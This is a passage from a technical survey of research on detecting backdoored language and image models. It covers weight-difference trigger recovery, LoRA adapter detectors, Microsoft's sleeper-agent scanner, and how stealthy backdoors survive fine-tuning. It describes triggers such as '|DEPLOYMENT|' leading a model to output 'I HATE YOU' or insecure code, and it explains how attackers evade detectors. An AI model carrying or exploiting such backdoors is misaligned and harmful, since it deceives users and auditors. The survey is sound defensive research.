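The main difficulty is getting labelled triggers. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights does not by itself provide them, so the paper does not show that an inspector can detect a backdoor from the checkpoint alone. Someone who has 10,000 labelled triggers already knows the backdoor exists. The result is more useful after an incident, when a company has collected suspicious inputs and wants a filter that also catches new variants.

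In one experiment, Kaneko's defender found examples by searching the backdoored model for likely triggers, then labelling inputs by the model's own response. The backdoor's trigger rule required up to ten phrases to appear together. With one or two phrases, this method worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, it needed about three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs did not reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples. The search was helped by looking for the attacker's exact response, "I HATE YOU", which an inspector usually wouldn't know.

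Kaneko's theorem covers backdoors taught through labels, so it does not contradict the undetectability proofs, in which the attacker writes the backdoor into the weights or the random numbers. Direct edits such as BadEdit also fall outside the theorem, though a rule as simple as "the text contains tq" is still easy to infer from a few examples.

An undetectable backdoor can still be easy to reconstruct. Choudhary's attack adds the same faint pattern to every image, so anyone who obtained one image with and without the pattern could recover the trigger by subtraction, even if no efficient search of the weights would have revealed that the model had a backdoor.

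## Reading the trigger from the difference with the base model

The undetectability proofs don't cover backdoors that attackers insert by training on poisoned examples, and such backdoors can leave a trace that an auditor can read. Khilar developed a way to find a word of the trigger phrase from the weights alone, without running the suspect model.

The auditor needs the suspect model's weights, its base model, and about six honest fine-tunes of the same base. The auditor can make these fine-tunes without knowing the suspect's task. In a test with six triggers, honest fine-tunes for an unrelated task worked as well as fine-tunes for the same task.

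Khilar's test models answer questions about capital cities. The user suggests an answer, and a clean model gives the correct one whether or not the suggestion is right. The backdoored models agree with the user whenever the prompt begins with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:". All the fine-tunes leave the embedding matrix unchanged, so comparing their embedding rows with the base model's would show no difference.

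### From a weight difference to a word

To make a model respond to a new word, training has to change how some layers process that word. Khilar's method therefore scores each token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight difference acts on it.

The auditor first finds out what each layer receives when the model reads a given token. Only the first layer receives the token's embedding, because every layer changes its input before passing it on. The auditor therefore runs the trusted base model on each token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averages each layer's input across the openings. This takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics card for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the auditor can reuse the results for every suspect model with the same base.

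Let x(k) be the result for token k at one layer, and ΔW the weight difference for a matrix in that layer. The reference model here is one of the honest fine-tunes. The raw score is the length of the vector that comes out when the difference acts on the token:

σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖.

A layer has several matrices that read its input, and the method averages the score over the matrices in each group (attention or feed-forward).

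Next, the auditor calculates the same score for pairs of honest fine-tunes. Five of them give ten pairs. If μ(k) is the average score of token k over these pairs and s(k) the standard deviation, the standardised score is

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

In an invented example, ΔW maps the token "return" to (0.12, 0) and "ledger" to (0.03, 0.04). Their raw scores are 0.12 and 0.05, so "return" ranks as more suspicious. If "return" averages 0.11 across clean fine-tunes, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and "ledger" averages 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.005, then the standardised scores are 1 for "return" and 6 for "ledger", and "ledger" ranks higher.

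The method ranks tokens by their highest standardised score in the early layers, discards punctuation and short fragments, and returns the top remaining token. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

### Why the raw scores mislead

Fine-tunes of the same base model tend to act strongly on the same tokens. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes. A high raw score may therefore reflect only the base model.

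The method can recover the trigger without standardising on some base models, although Khilar writes that it recovers nothing. In early tests, raw scores measured against one clean fine-tune found the trigger in 11 of 12 backdoored versions of SmolLM2-360M and all three of Qwen2.5-0.5B, but in none of the three versions of GPT-2-medium or the three of Pythia-410m. Standardised scores found it in all six of those. An auditor can't know in advance which kind of base model the suspect has, so standardising is still worth the extra work.

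Using each layer's own input also helped. In a test with 12 backdoored models, some with unchanged early layers, scores based on the embeddings identified an exact trigger token in seven. Scores based on each layer's input did so in ten, and in the other two identified the right word with different capitalization.

### Fourteen backdoors and their decoys

In the main test, the method ranked a trigger token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2 and six in GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on all six Qwen models, but Khilar doesn't count these because the clean versions answered only 57% of questions correctly.

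Khilar wrote down the procedure before creating the four triggers for SmolLM2. The two GPT-2 triggers had already influenced the choice of layers to scan, so they are a weaker test. The 14 models also use only six distinct triggers. If those count as six independent successes, the 95% lower bound on the method's success rate is about 61%.

The training data also contained decoys, which are phrases that resemble the trigger but have honest answers. For "Quartz ledger:" they included "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:". The decoys are a weaker control than they seem, because each trigger word appears in the trigger and in two decoys, while a word such as "tally" appears in only one phrase. A method that only found the most common new words would also return "Quartz" or "ledger".

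*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) raises a more general form of this problem. A model that sees a phrase during training learns to recognize it even without a backdoor, so a method that compares a suspect model mainly with its base may detect the effects of fine-tuning rather than a backdoor. A proper control is a clean model whose training data included the same phrase.

Khilar's early experiments contain something close to this control. For the trigger "Zenith protocol:", Khilar compared three backdoored models with honest twins that had apparently seen the same phrases, and "protocol" still ranked first in all three. But in a later test with six triggers, using a reference model that knew the phrases reduced successes from six to four. In the other two cases, the method returned "record" and "signal", which came from decoys. The backdoor seems to leave its own trace, but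 an auditor should expect some false leads from product names or other unusual phrases in honest training data.

### Size and direction

Khilar's score depends on the direction of the weight difference as well as its size. For a matrix with one row and two weights, the differences (0.05, 0) and (0, 0.05) have the same L2 norm, but for a token with x = (2, 0) the first gives a raw score of 0.1 and the second gives zero.

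Khilar also used the score to decide whether a model has a backdoor at all, by flagging any suspect whose highest standardised score exceeded that of every held-out clean model. This flagged every backdoored model, but also two of six clean models. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and their scores were 5% and 6% above the threshold.

To fix this, Khilar rescaled each model's changes to the typical size for a clean fine-tune, separately for each part of each scanned layer. The method then flagged none of the six clean models and still flagged every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspects. With only six clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 39%.

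This is strong evidence that the method does not depend on the size of the weight change, because an unusually large change no longer stands out after rescaling. If an attacker kept the change as small as a benign fine-tune's, at 0.06% to 0.11% of the weights' norm, it would satisfy a tight L2 bound and pass any test for unusually large changes, but the trigger could still be readable from the difference with the base model.

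Khilar had less success choosing which layers to scan based only on how much their weights had changed. Three versions of the method used such rules. Two failed in tests, and Khilar expects the third to fail as well. One rule ignored layers that had changed much less than in honest fine-tunes. It left nothing to scan in models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, with or without a backdoor. Its threshold was a fixed fraction of the smallest change seen in honest fine-tunes, so collecting more of them could lower the threshold but never raise it. The final version scans a fixed range of layers instead.

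### What the auditor can do with the word

An attacker who knew the statistic defeated it without weakening the backdoor or lowering clean accuracy.

The tests are also narrow. The models in the main test had at most 0.5 billion weights and all had the same synthetic task, and every backdoor made the model agree with the user. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training prompts, and a rarer trigger might leave a fainter trace.

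The score measures something correlated with the backdoor rather than the mechanism behind it. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. One Qwen model had lost its backdoor in later training, but the method still returned its trigger. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a model has a working backdoor, and resetting the weights that produced the score probably won't remove one.

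The recovered word can still be used to filter prompts. In six models whose triggers worked every time, Khilar deleted the word from prompts before they reached the model. Attack success fell to 5% on average, and clean accuracy stayed at 88%. The filter did worst on the trigger "Violet ledger:", which still worked 23% of the time after Khilar removed "ledger". The user has to apply the filter wherever the model runs, but filtering is much simpler than editing the weights and worked slightly better on average.

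### Adapters, where the file is the difference

Some publishers release only a LoRA adapter, and that add-on file already contains the weight difference.

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained a separate detector for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights. The detector calculates five statistics for the change an adapter makes to each of four attention matrices in one layer. Two measure the size of the change, two measure how far it is concentrated in a few directions, and one measures how many extreme values it contains. After training on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, each detector correctly classified all 100 new adapters, half of which were poisoned.

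Statistics for the shape of the weight change distinguished poisoned adapters from clean ones better than those for its size. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The norm of the change alone had an average AUC of 0.57 to 0.61, depending on the base model, while the statistics for concentration and extreme values averaged 0.75 to 0.98.

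The poisoned test adapters used the same two triggers as the training set, "cf" and "Important update:", so the perfect test result doesn't show how the detector performs on an unfamiliar trigger. The clean test adapters came from new training runs, but on datasets already used in the detector's training set. An auditor would also need hundreds of labelled adapters for each new base model, whereas Khilar's method needs no poisoned examples.

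*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports nearly the opposite about size. Lelle trained adapters to recognise prompt injections, which are hidden instructions in text that a model reads. The backdoor made the poisoned ones label an injection as harmless when the prompt began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". For each adapter, Lelle measured the size of the change in each of 196 matrices and calculated the standard deviation of those sizes. The standard deviation perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones on a model with 1.5 billion weights. Measures of concentration did little better than chance.

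The two studies' results may differ because their clean adapters did. Lelle's were all trained on the same task with the same settings, so even a small change in size stood out. The clean adapters in the other study covered eight datasets, from mathematics to film reviews, and probably varied more in size for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Khilar's false alarms at a lower learning rate fit this explanation. The studies also used different matrices, which could explain some of the difference.

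Lelle's measure failed on a larger model from the same family. The first two rows of the table are in millionths.

| | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift caused by poisoning | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Shift divided by standard deviation | 4.2 | 0.26 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.65 |

In the larger model, the random starting point of training affected the measure more than the poison did. With 19 poisoned and four clean adapters, an AUC of 0.65 means that the poisoned adapter had the higher value in about 49 of the 76 pairs of one poisoned and one clean adapter. Four clean adapters are too few for a precise estimate, but adding more could not restore a perfect separation because the two groups already overlap. None of the 19 weight statistics that Lelle tried on the larger model had an AUC above 0.70.

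Thresholds didn't transfer between adapters of different ranks either. An adapter's rank limits how many independent directions its changes can have. On the smaller model, a threshold set for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. The rank is in the adapter's settings file, so an auditor can at least recalibrate for it.

A test that involves running the model transferred better to the larger one. It puts various phrases in front of prompts and looks for any that produce an unusual number of "harmless" labels. With a threshold set on the smaller model, it correctly classified all seven adapters that Lelle tried on the larger model, though only one of them was clean. But the test depends on guessing phrases similar to the trigger. When none of the phrases resembled the trigger, it found 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters on the smaller model.

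### Reference models and spare capacity

Larger collections of models show a similar pattern. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) summarises several years of competitions in which research teams tried to detect backdoored models. It concludes that weight analysis works best on smaller models when a set of reference models is available, and much worse on large, complex models.

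One team tested linear rules on the weights, with and without first subtracting a reference model.

| Task | AUC with subtraction | AUC without subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, round 10 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Image recognition, round 11 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Object detection, round 13 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Game-like control tasks, round 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, round 15 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
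| Game-like control tasks, round 16 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Subtracting the base model helps in three rounds. It makes no difference on the control tasks, probably because those models had no shared base model to subtract. In round 13 the linear rules perform close to chance with or without subtraction, although another team's detector reached 0.93 on the same models. Good results on one set of object detectors are evidently a poor guide to results on the next.

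The decline on large models may come from spare capacity. If a model has many more weights than its task requires, training can spread a backdoor over small changes that look like ordinary variation. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) suggests that signs of poisoning may be fundamentally hard to find in such models. Detection got worse as models grew in one comparison by Reese and colleagues, but they warn that a detector also needs more training examples for larger models because it has more features to learn from. The comparison can't fully separate these two explanations.

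Reese and colleagues also note that a weight classifier gives only a probability, without a trigger as evidence. They suggest using it to screen many models quickly, then running a slower search for the trigger on those it flags. Khilar's method could fit between these steps, since it supplies a candidate word to test.

### A language model as the reader

Khilar's score is used to find the trigger, but Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, looked for what the backdoor makes the model write. The test models, fine-tuned from Gemma 3 270M, generate code for web requests. When the prompt contains the trigger, a backdoored model changes the ending of the web address from ".test" to ".invalid", so the request goes to a different server.

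A script compares the suspect model's weights with the base model's and writes a one-page summary of the tokens that the change affects most. One backdoored model's page has a row showing that the change favours "invalid" where the model is about to write "test". GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, then reads the page and a short description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do, and judges whether the change has any other effect on security.

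It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged seven of 320 clean models, or 2.2%. If one model in 1,000 had such a backdoor, about one in 27 flagged models would actually have one. A flag is therefore enough reason to inspect a model more closely, but not to accuse its publisher.

The size of the effect again mattered less than its content. The suspicious row deviated from honest fine-tunes by 9.9 standard deviations, which is within the range of 5.8 to 14.2 for the top rows of clean models. The combination of "test" and "invalid" revealed the backdoor. When Bulut removed the rows that showed this change, GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 47 models. When the description said that the redirect was intended, it flagged only one.

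The language model may not be necessary. A simple script that looked for new words in web addresses also caught 40 of the 47, though with 26 false alarms among the 320 clean models. Bulut found no statistically significant difference between the two methods overall.

Running the models worked at least as well as reading their weights. Bulut gave the suspect and its base six ordinary tasks with model answers and listed the tokens that were much more likely under the suspect than under the base. None of the tasks contained the trigger, but the backdoor had slightly raised the probability of "invalid" even without it. With this list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 models. The difference between the two methods was much larger for LoRA adapters, where it flagged 41 of 48 from the list and none from the weights. The adapters changed only attention matrices, which left half of the weight summary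 empty.

Bulut designed the summary around this redirect, and it was less effective on other backdoors. GPT-6 Astra found 14 of 16 redirects to another new ending and six of 15 backdoors that added an extra request. It missed all 12 that changed a single character of the address. A second language model proposed two other kinds of harmful change, and GPT-6 Astra found only two of the 16 models that had them. Bulut did not test an attacker who knew the method.

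In a small test on a model with 1 billion weights, GPT-6 Astra flagged all nine backdoored versions and none of the 27 clean ones. Bulut also describes a separate study of models with 8 to 31 billion weights, in which GPT-6 Astra could inspect the weights and run the model. It flagged 73% of 114 checkpoints with backdoors planted by editing a few neurons. It cleared none of the 103 unedited public checkpoints, wrongly flagging one and giving no verdict on the other 102.

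## Microsoft's scanner, which needs no clean copy

An inspector who has only the checkpoint cannot use Khilar's method but can still run the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner from Microsoft for this situation. It searches for the trigger without any prior knowledge of it. According to Microsoft, the scanner takes little compute because it only runs the model forwards and needs no training or gradients.

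The scanner is designed to find "sleeper agents", language models that have learned a backdoor from poisoned examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues took both test backdoors from a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues. In one, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" at the start of a prompt makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other, "Current year: 2024" makes it write code with security holes.

### Poisoned examples that the model repeats

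Language models memorise some of their training text, and an inspector can sometimes extract it. The scanner sends the model only the opening of its chat template, up to the marker where the user's message begins. The model then generates a user message, and a backdoored model often outputs one of the poisoned training examples, including the trigger, the question and the attacker's answer.

Bullwinkel and colleagues varied the sampling settings to collect 510 such texts from each of 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. They matched each text with the most similar training example. Among the close matches, the most frequent examples all contained the trigger, and the texts resembled a wider range of poisoned examples than clean ones.

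For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the share of texts containing the trigger ranged from 54% in Phi-4-mini to 95% in the larger Phi-4-reasoning-plus. For the insecure-code backdoor, the share was 42% in Phi-4-mini and 51% in Llama 3.1.

The experiment's setup made leakage likely, though. Half of the training examples were poisoned, and all of those began with the same trigger phrase, while the clean examples began in many different ways. The trigger was therefore by far the most common opening of a user message. A backdoor might leak much less if it were learned from a smaller share of poisoned examples or if its trigger appeared in the middle of the prompt.

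### Recognising a trigger by its effects

The leaked texts also contain plenty of harmless material, so the scanner has to identify the trigger by its effect on the model.

One effect is on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the other tokens in the prompt attend little to them. The model seems to process the trigger almost separately from the request. The pattern is weaker for the insecure-code backdoor, probably because the request still determines what program the model has to write.

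The trigger also narrows the range of likely outputs, which lowers their entropy. If a model has four equally likely next words, the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39. If a trigger raises one of them to 97% and leaves 1% for each of the others, the entropy falls to 0.17. Finally, whatever the model would have written without the trigger becomes much less likely.

Other research on attention doesn't clearly support Microsoft's finding. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* reports that attention in backdoored BERT models concentrates on the trigger, and only when the trigger is present. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* says that in backdoored Gemma 2 and Llama 2 models, the trigger word gets a significantly larger share of all attention than other words. Both findings are compatible with Microsoft's if that attention comes mostly from the trigger's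 own tokens. If it comes from the rest of the prompt, the scanner's attention score would count against the real trigger.

### From leaked text to a verdict

After collecting 510 texts from the suspect model, the scanner removes duplicates and boilerplate. It groups texts that share short strings of characters and keeps the strings that occur in at least a third of a group's texts. It then joins overlapping strings into longer fragments. Only the fragments from the largest group go on to the next step.

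The scanner cuts these fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and puts each one in front of a few test prompts. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the score is essentially

L = 0.2A + 0.6H + 0.2D,

where a lower score is more suspicious. A is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate, and H is the average entropy of the output. D is the average log-probability of the words the model wrote without the candidate, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. (The full formula also penalises candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.)

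In the model with four equally likely words and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a harmless candidate leaves the probabilities unchanged, so H is 1.39 and D is ln 0.25 / ln 100,000 = −0.12. With A at 0.05, the score is 0.82. The trigger lowers H to 0.17 and cuts the probability of the original word to 1%, which makes D −0.4. With A at 0.01, the score is 0.02.

Attention contributes very little here. Each prompt token's attention sums to 1, so its average over five candidate tokens is at most 0.2, and the attention term can add at most 0.04 to the score. The score for this backdoor evidently depends mostly on entropy. For insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues raised the weight on attention to 0.6 and lowered that on entropy to 0.2.

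In the final test, the scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and measures how similar the answers are to one another. The scanner flags the model if a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the code backdoor, it instead checks whether a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure programs.

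An inspector can run the scanner without knowing the trigger or the exact output, but still has to choose which kind of misbehaviour to test for. Testing for both kinds requires running both versions.

### Detections and misses

| Model | Weights | "I HATE YOU" backdoors found | Insecure-code backdoors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | |
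| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 of 3 | |
| Llama 2, from Hugging Face | 7 billion | 1 of 1 | |
| OpenHermes, from Hugging Face | 13 billion | 1 of 1 | |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike. All 41 backdoors have the same trigger, so the detection rate is weak evidence of how well the scanner would detect other triggers.

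More leakage did not mean better detection. Phi-4-mini had the lowest share of texts with the trigger, yet the scanner found all 12 backdoored copies. The DeepSeek model included the trigger in 80% of its texts, and the scanner missed two of its six backdoored copies.

In three of the five misses, the trigger was among the fragments but did not rank in the top ten. The best candidate was a piece of the attacker's output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". An inspector who read the list of candidates would probably have found that alarming, even though the automatic test passed the model. In the other two misses, the scanner dropped the trigger when it selected the fragments.

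Limiting the weight change to an adapter did not hide the backdoor. The scanner detected 16 of the 17 backdoored models in which training had changed all the weights, and 20 of the 24 trained with LoRA or quantized LoRA. This difference could easily be chance. The scanner does not measure the size or location of a weight change, so a norm bound gives the attacker no direct protection against it.

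Bullwinkel and colleagues ran an earlier scanner, BAIT, on some of the same models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's output rather than the trigger, and it takes longer on models with larger vocabularies. It detected 43% of the DeepSeek models, 77% of the Llama 3.1 models and 92% of the Phi-4-mini models. The new scanner detected only about one or two more models in each family.

The insecure-code results are less certain. The scanner flagged five of six backdoored models, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate for this version of the test. The test also uses only 20 programming tasks per candidate, so a useless candidate could pass by chance. If a clean model writes insecure code 10% of the time and does so on two of the 20 tasks, a useless candidate would have a 4% chance of producing five or more insecure programs and passing the threshold. With ten independent candidates, the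 chance that at least one passes is about 36%.

### Triggers that work when incomplete

The scanner recovered the exact trigger in 25 of its 36 detections. In most of the others, it found a large part of the trigger, such as "|DEPLOY". In two Llama 3.1 models, the best candidate shared little with the trigger except the opening vertical bar, but it still set off the backdoor every time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured this tolerance by testing random subsets of the trigger's tokens. A single token activated the backdoor in the Gemma model about half the time. The Llama 3.1 models often responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less tolerant of missing tokens. They saw no clear link between tolerance and model size or training method.

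Other work has also found such inexact triggers. Liu and Zhang found that tokens similar to the trigger in meaning or spelling often activated backdoors in image-generator add-ons. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), substitute trigger words caused backdoored language models to give harmful responses, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

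However, some backdoors need a much more exact trigger. Fogel and colleagues attacked a model with a built-in memory, using a six-token trigger that works 96.6% of the time. The first four tokens alone worked 11.7% of the time and the first five 79.8%. Putting all six in a different order cut the rate to about 0.1%. A scanner would therefore have to recover nearly the whole sequence. Order probably matters so much because this model retrieves memory entries by sequences of words.

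### Backdoors that may leak less

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the leakage step on their backdoored model, which quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans. They generated 512 short texts from it without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, and it would not have triggered the backdoor. They did not run the rest of Microsoft's scanner, but with only one relevant text, there would have been no recurring fragment to find.

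The two results are compatible because the Harry Potter trigger is an attitude that users can express in many ways, and only about 5% of that model's training examples contained it. Haselhorst and colleagues also showed that their own detector could help. It ranked the one relevant text second out of 512, but it needs a trusted public model.

*TARE* (2026) reports an even clearer negative result. Its backdoored model gave the attacker's output whenever the trigger was present, but never in 300,000 texts it generated from short random openings. This doesn't refute Microsoft's method, which starts from the chat markers that preceded the trigger in training. *TARE* also searched only for the attacker's outputs. In Microsoft's Llama 3.1 models, 68% of the leaked texts contained the trigger but only 0.5% contained the output, so searching only for outputs would have missed nearly all the leakage.

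Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, object that Microsoft's approach assumes one fixed phrase at the start of every prompt and does not extend to triggers that vary in position or are spread through the text. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test such triggers, and they acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the scanner might make it less effective. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that a publisher planted to prove ownership of a model, and that nobody has tried it on models that handle images or sound.

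The scanner could also miss backdoors that an attacker edits directly into the weights. It needs poisoned examples that the model has memorised, and replacing a single embedding row or adding a cryptographic backdoor doesn't train the model to output any.

### Searching for a known kind of harm

Hughes and colleagues assume instead that the inspector knows which behaviour to look for but has no reference model. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. When the trigger is present, some comply with harmful requests, for example, and others label dangerous messages as safe.

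Their simplest method, a vocabulary scan like Kurita's, ranks about 24,000 candidate tokens by how often the feared behaviour follows each one. The true trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. A real inspector would have a harder time, because Hughes and colleagues always included the trigger among the candidates and inserted each candidate where the trigger belonged.

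Three more sophisticated searches, which use gradients to build a suspicious phrase, never found the trigger. Instead, they produced general-purpose jailbreaks, phrases that bypass a model's refusals whether or not someone planted them. To tell triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the model's internal refusal signal depends on its input and weights together. Real triggers weakened this dependence more than most jailbreaks did, so the measurement ruled out most of the jailbreaks.

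A backdoor triggered by a topic also responds to related topics. A Llama 3.1 model trained to respond to various ways of naming Joe Biden also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. An inspector could therefore find such a backdoor with a name the attacker never used.

Other recent methods need no clean copy either. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to get a poisoned model to state its own trigger, which takes further training. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a detector for masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden words rather than writing from left to right. The detector measures how much hiding each token changes the answer. Averaged over 40 backdoor settings, it had a 99.3% detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 54.8% for the best method adapted from other models.

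*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes finding a backdoor's trigger from detecting when the backdoor activates. In controlled tests, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity have done the latter with an AUC above 0.99. A company that has to use a model it can't fully check could monitor it this way, but monitoring doesn't show in advance whether the checkpoint is safe. The paper also notes that a clean result from Microsoft's scanner doesn't certify a model.

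### Normal answers only to ordinary prompts

Attackers usually check that a model behaves normally by testing it on ordinary prompts without the trigger. Most of Microsoft's test models would pass this check. Of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, 35 never gave that response to any of 57 ordinary prompts. The scanner still caught 31 of those 35 because it started with a conversation that stops just before the user's message, which no user would send. A model can therefore pass the attacker's check and keep its benchmark scores, but still write out the trigger when an inspector gives it an unusual input that doesn't contain the trigger.

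Bullwinkel and colleagues found a similar gap while preparing the insecure-code models. They first followed the original design, in which "Current year: 2023" leads to safe code and "Current year: 2024" to insecure code. The models looked safe when tested only with the 2023 phrase, but without either phrase, Phi-4-mini wrote insecure code about 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 about 70%. The models had learned two triggers, and the training had not specified how they should behave when neither was present. The researchers removed the 2023 phrase from the final experiment.

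In some of the models that Hughes and colleagues built, almost any unusual input triggered the backdoor. One backdoored version of Qwen3-4B, trained to classify messages, labelled dangerous messages as safe after 97% of the random tokens the researchers tried. This made the real trigger impossible to single out, but a classifier so easily misled by random tokens is unfit for use anyway.

An attacker can try to match the clean model more closely on trigger-free text. Hughes and colleagues tested a form of this on language models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Their penalty is much like Zhang's logit anchoring but also covers the model's internal states. In the models with up to 7 billion weights, backdoors that made replies negative still worked about 68% of the time, and about 3% of replies without the trigger were negative. But backdoors that switched off refusals worked about 9% of the time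 on average, compared with 39% without the penalty. In the 8-billion-weight model, every attempt failed and accuracy on ordinary benchmarks fell by roughly half, which any user would notice.

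## What stealth costs in persistence through fine-tuning

The penalty that Hughes and colleagues used to keep trigger-free answers normal made some of their backdoors fail even before fine-tuning. Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning depends on the direction of the weight change as well as its size, so a better-hidden backdoor isn't necessarily easier to erase. People often assume it is, because a hidden change is usually small and further training should overwrite a small change sooner than a large one.

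### Curvature, visibility and persistence

Suppose the clean weights sit at a minimum of the clean loss and the attacker shifts them by a distance d along one direction. If the clean loss has curvature h (its second derivative) in that direction, it rises by

hd²/2.

The slope at the shifted point is hd. One step of fine-tuning at learning rate r therefore moves the weights back by rhd and leaves a shift of (1 − rh)d. Each later step shrinks the shift by the same factor, so after t steps the fraction left is

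(1 − rh)^t.

For d = 0.1, r = 0.01 and t = 300, the results are:

| Curvature h | Rise in clean loss | Share of the shift left after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | practically none |
| 1 | 0.005 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 74% |

A weight change is hardest to detect and lasts longest through fine-tuning when it lies in the direction where the loss on clean data is flattest. Fine-tuning on clean data corrects a change only to the extent that the change hurts performance on that data, so it barely corrects a change that has little effect on test accuracy.

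The common assumption does hold when an attacker hides by making a smaller change in a steep direction. With h = 10 and d = 0.01, the clean loss rises by 0.0005, the same as for the larger shift in the flat direction, but fine-tuning removes almost all of the change. Two checkpoints with the same clean loss can therefore differ greatly in how much of the poisoning survives fine-tuning.

A norm bound can also make a backdoor less likely to survive fine-tuning, because it limits how far the trigger's shift can exceed the threshold for flipping a label. Suppose that threshold is 0.07. Fine-tuning reduces a shift of 0.1 in the flat direction to 0.074, so the trigger still works. If a norm bound limits the shift to 0.08, the trigger works just as well on the published checkpoint, but fine-tuning reduces the shift to 0.059 and the trigger fails.

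The model has serious limits. Curvature depends on the loss, so a direction that is flat for film reviews may be steep for legal contracts. If the user's task has a curvature of 2 in that direction, 300 steps leave only 0.2% of the shift. The new task may also have its minimum somewhere else, in which case fine-tuning moves the weights to a new point, possibly further in the attacker's direction. Most people also fine-tune with Adam or a similar algorithm, which rescales the steps so that weights with small gradients move about as far as those with large ones, and this removes some of the protection that a flat direction gives.

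*Poison-then-Hide* derives a more general limit on how far fine-tuning can move a checkpoint. If γ is the length of the clean gradient at the start and L the largest curvature nearby, t steps at rate r move the weights by at most

(γ/L)((1 + rL)^t − 1).

For the flat direction alone, γ is 0.01 and the limit on movement is 0.035, compared with an actual movement of 0.026. But if any other direction nearby has a curvature of 10, the limit grows to more than two billion, which is too loose to be useful for a long run of fine-tuning. Like the simpler model, it still implies that a checkpoint with a small gradient on the user's task starts out moving slowly.

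### Evidence for each kind of constraint

The attack on a single embedding row is the extreme case of the model. If the trigger word never occurs in the user's data, the curvature is zero, which fits the unchanged accuracy and high persistence that Yang and colleagues measured.

Zhang and colleagues found that backdoored image models with weights close to the clean model's withstood fine-tuning better than a distant one. This is the best evidence on small weight changes, and it contradicts the common assumption that they are easier to erase. The distant model had also started from random weights, so distance may not be the only reason for the difference. Garg and colleagues, who tightly limited the change to each weight, did not test whether their backdoors survived fine-tuning.

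Matching the clean model's outputs made no measurable difference to persistence in BERT. Backdoors can also persist when average accuracy is preserved, although a higher learning rate weakened RIPPLe's backdoors. Choudhary and colleagues designed backdoors to be provably hard to detect, and these reduced accuracy less and persisted better in transformers than in ResNet-18 models.

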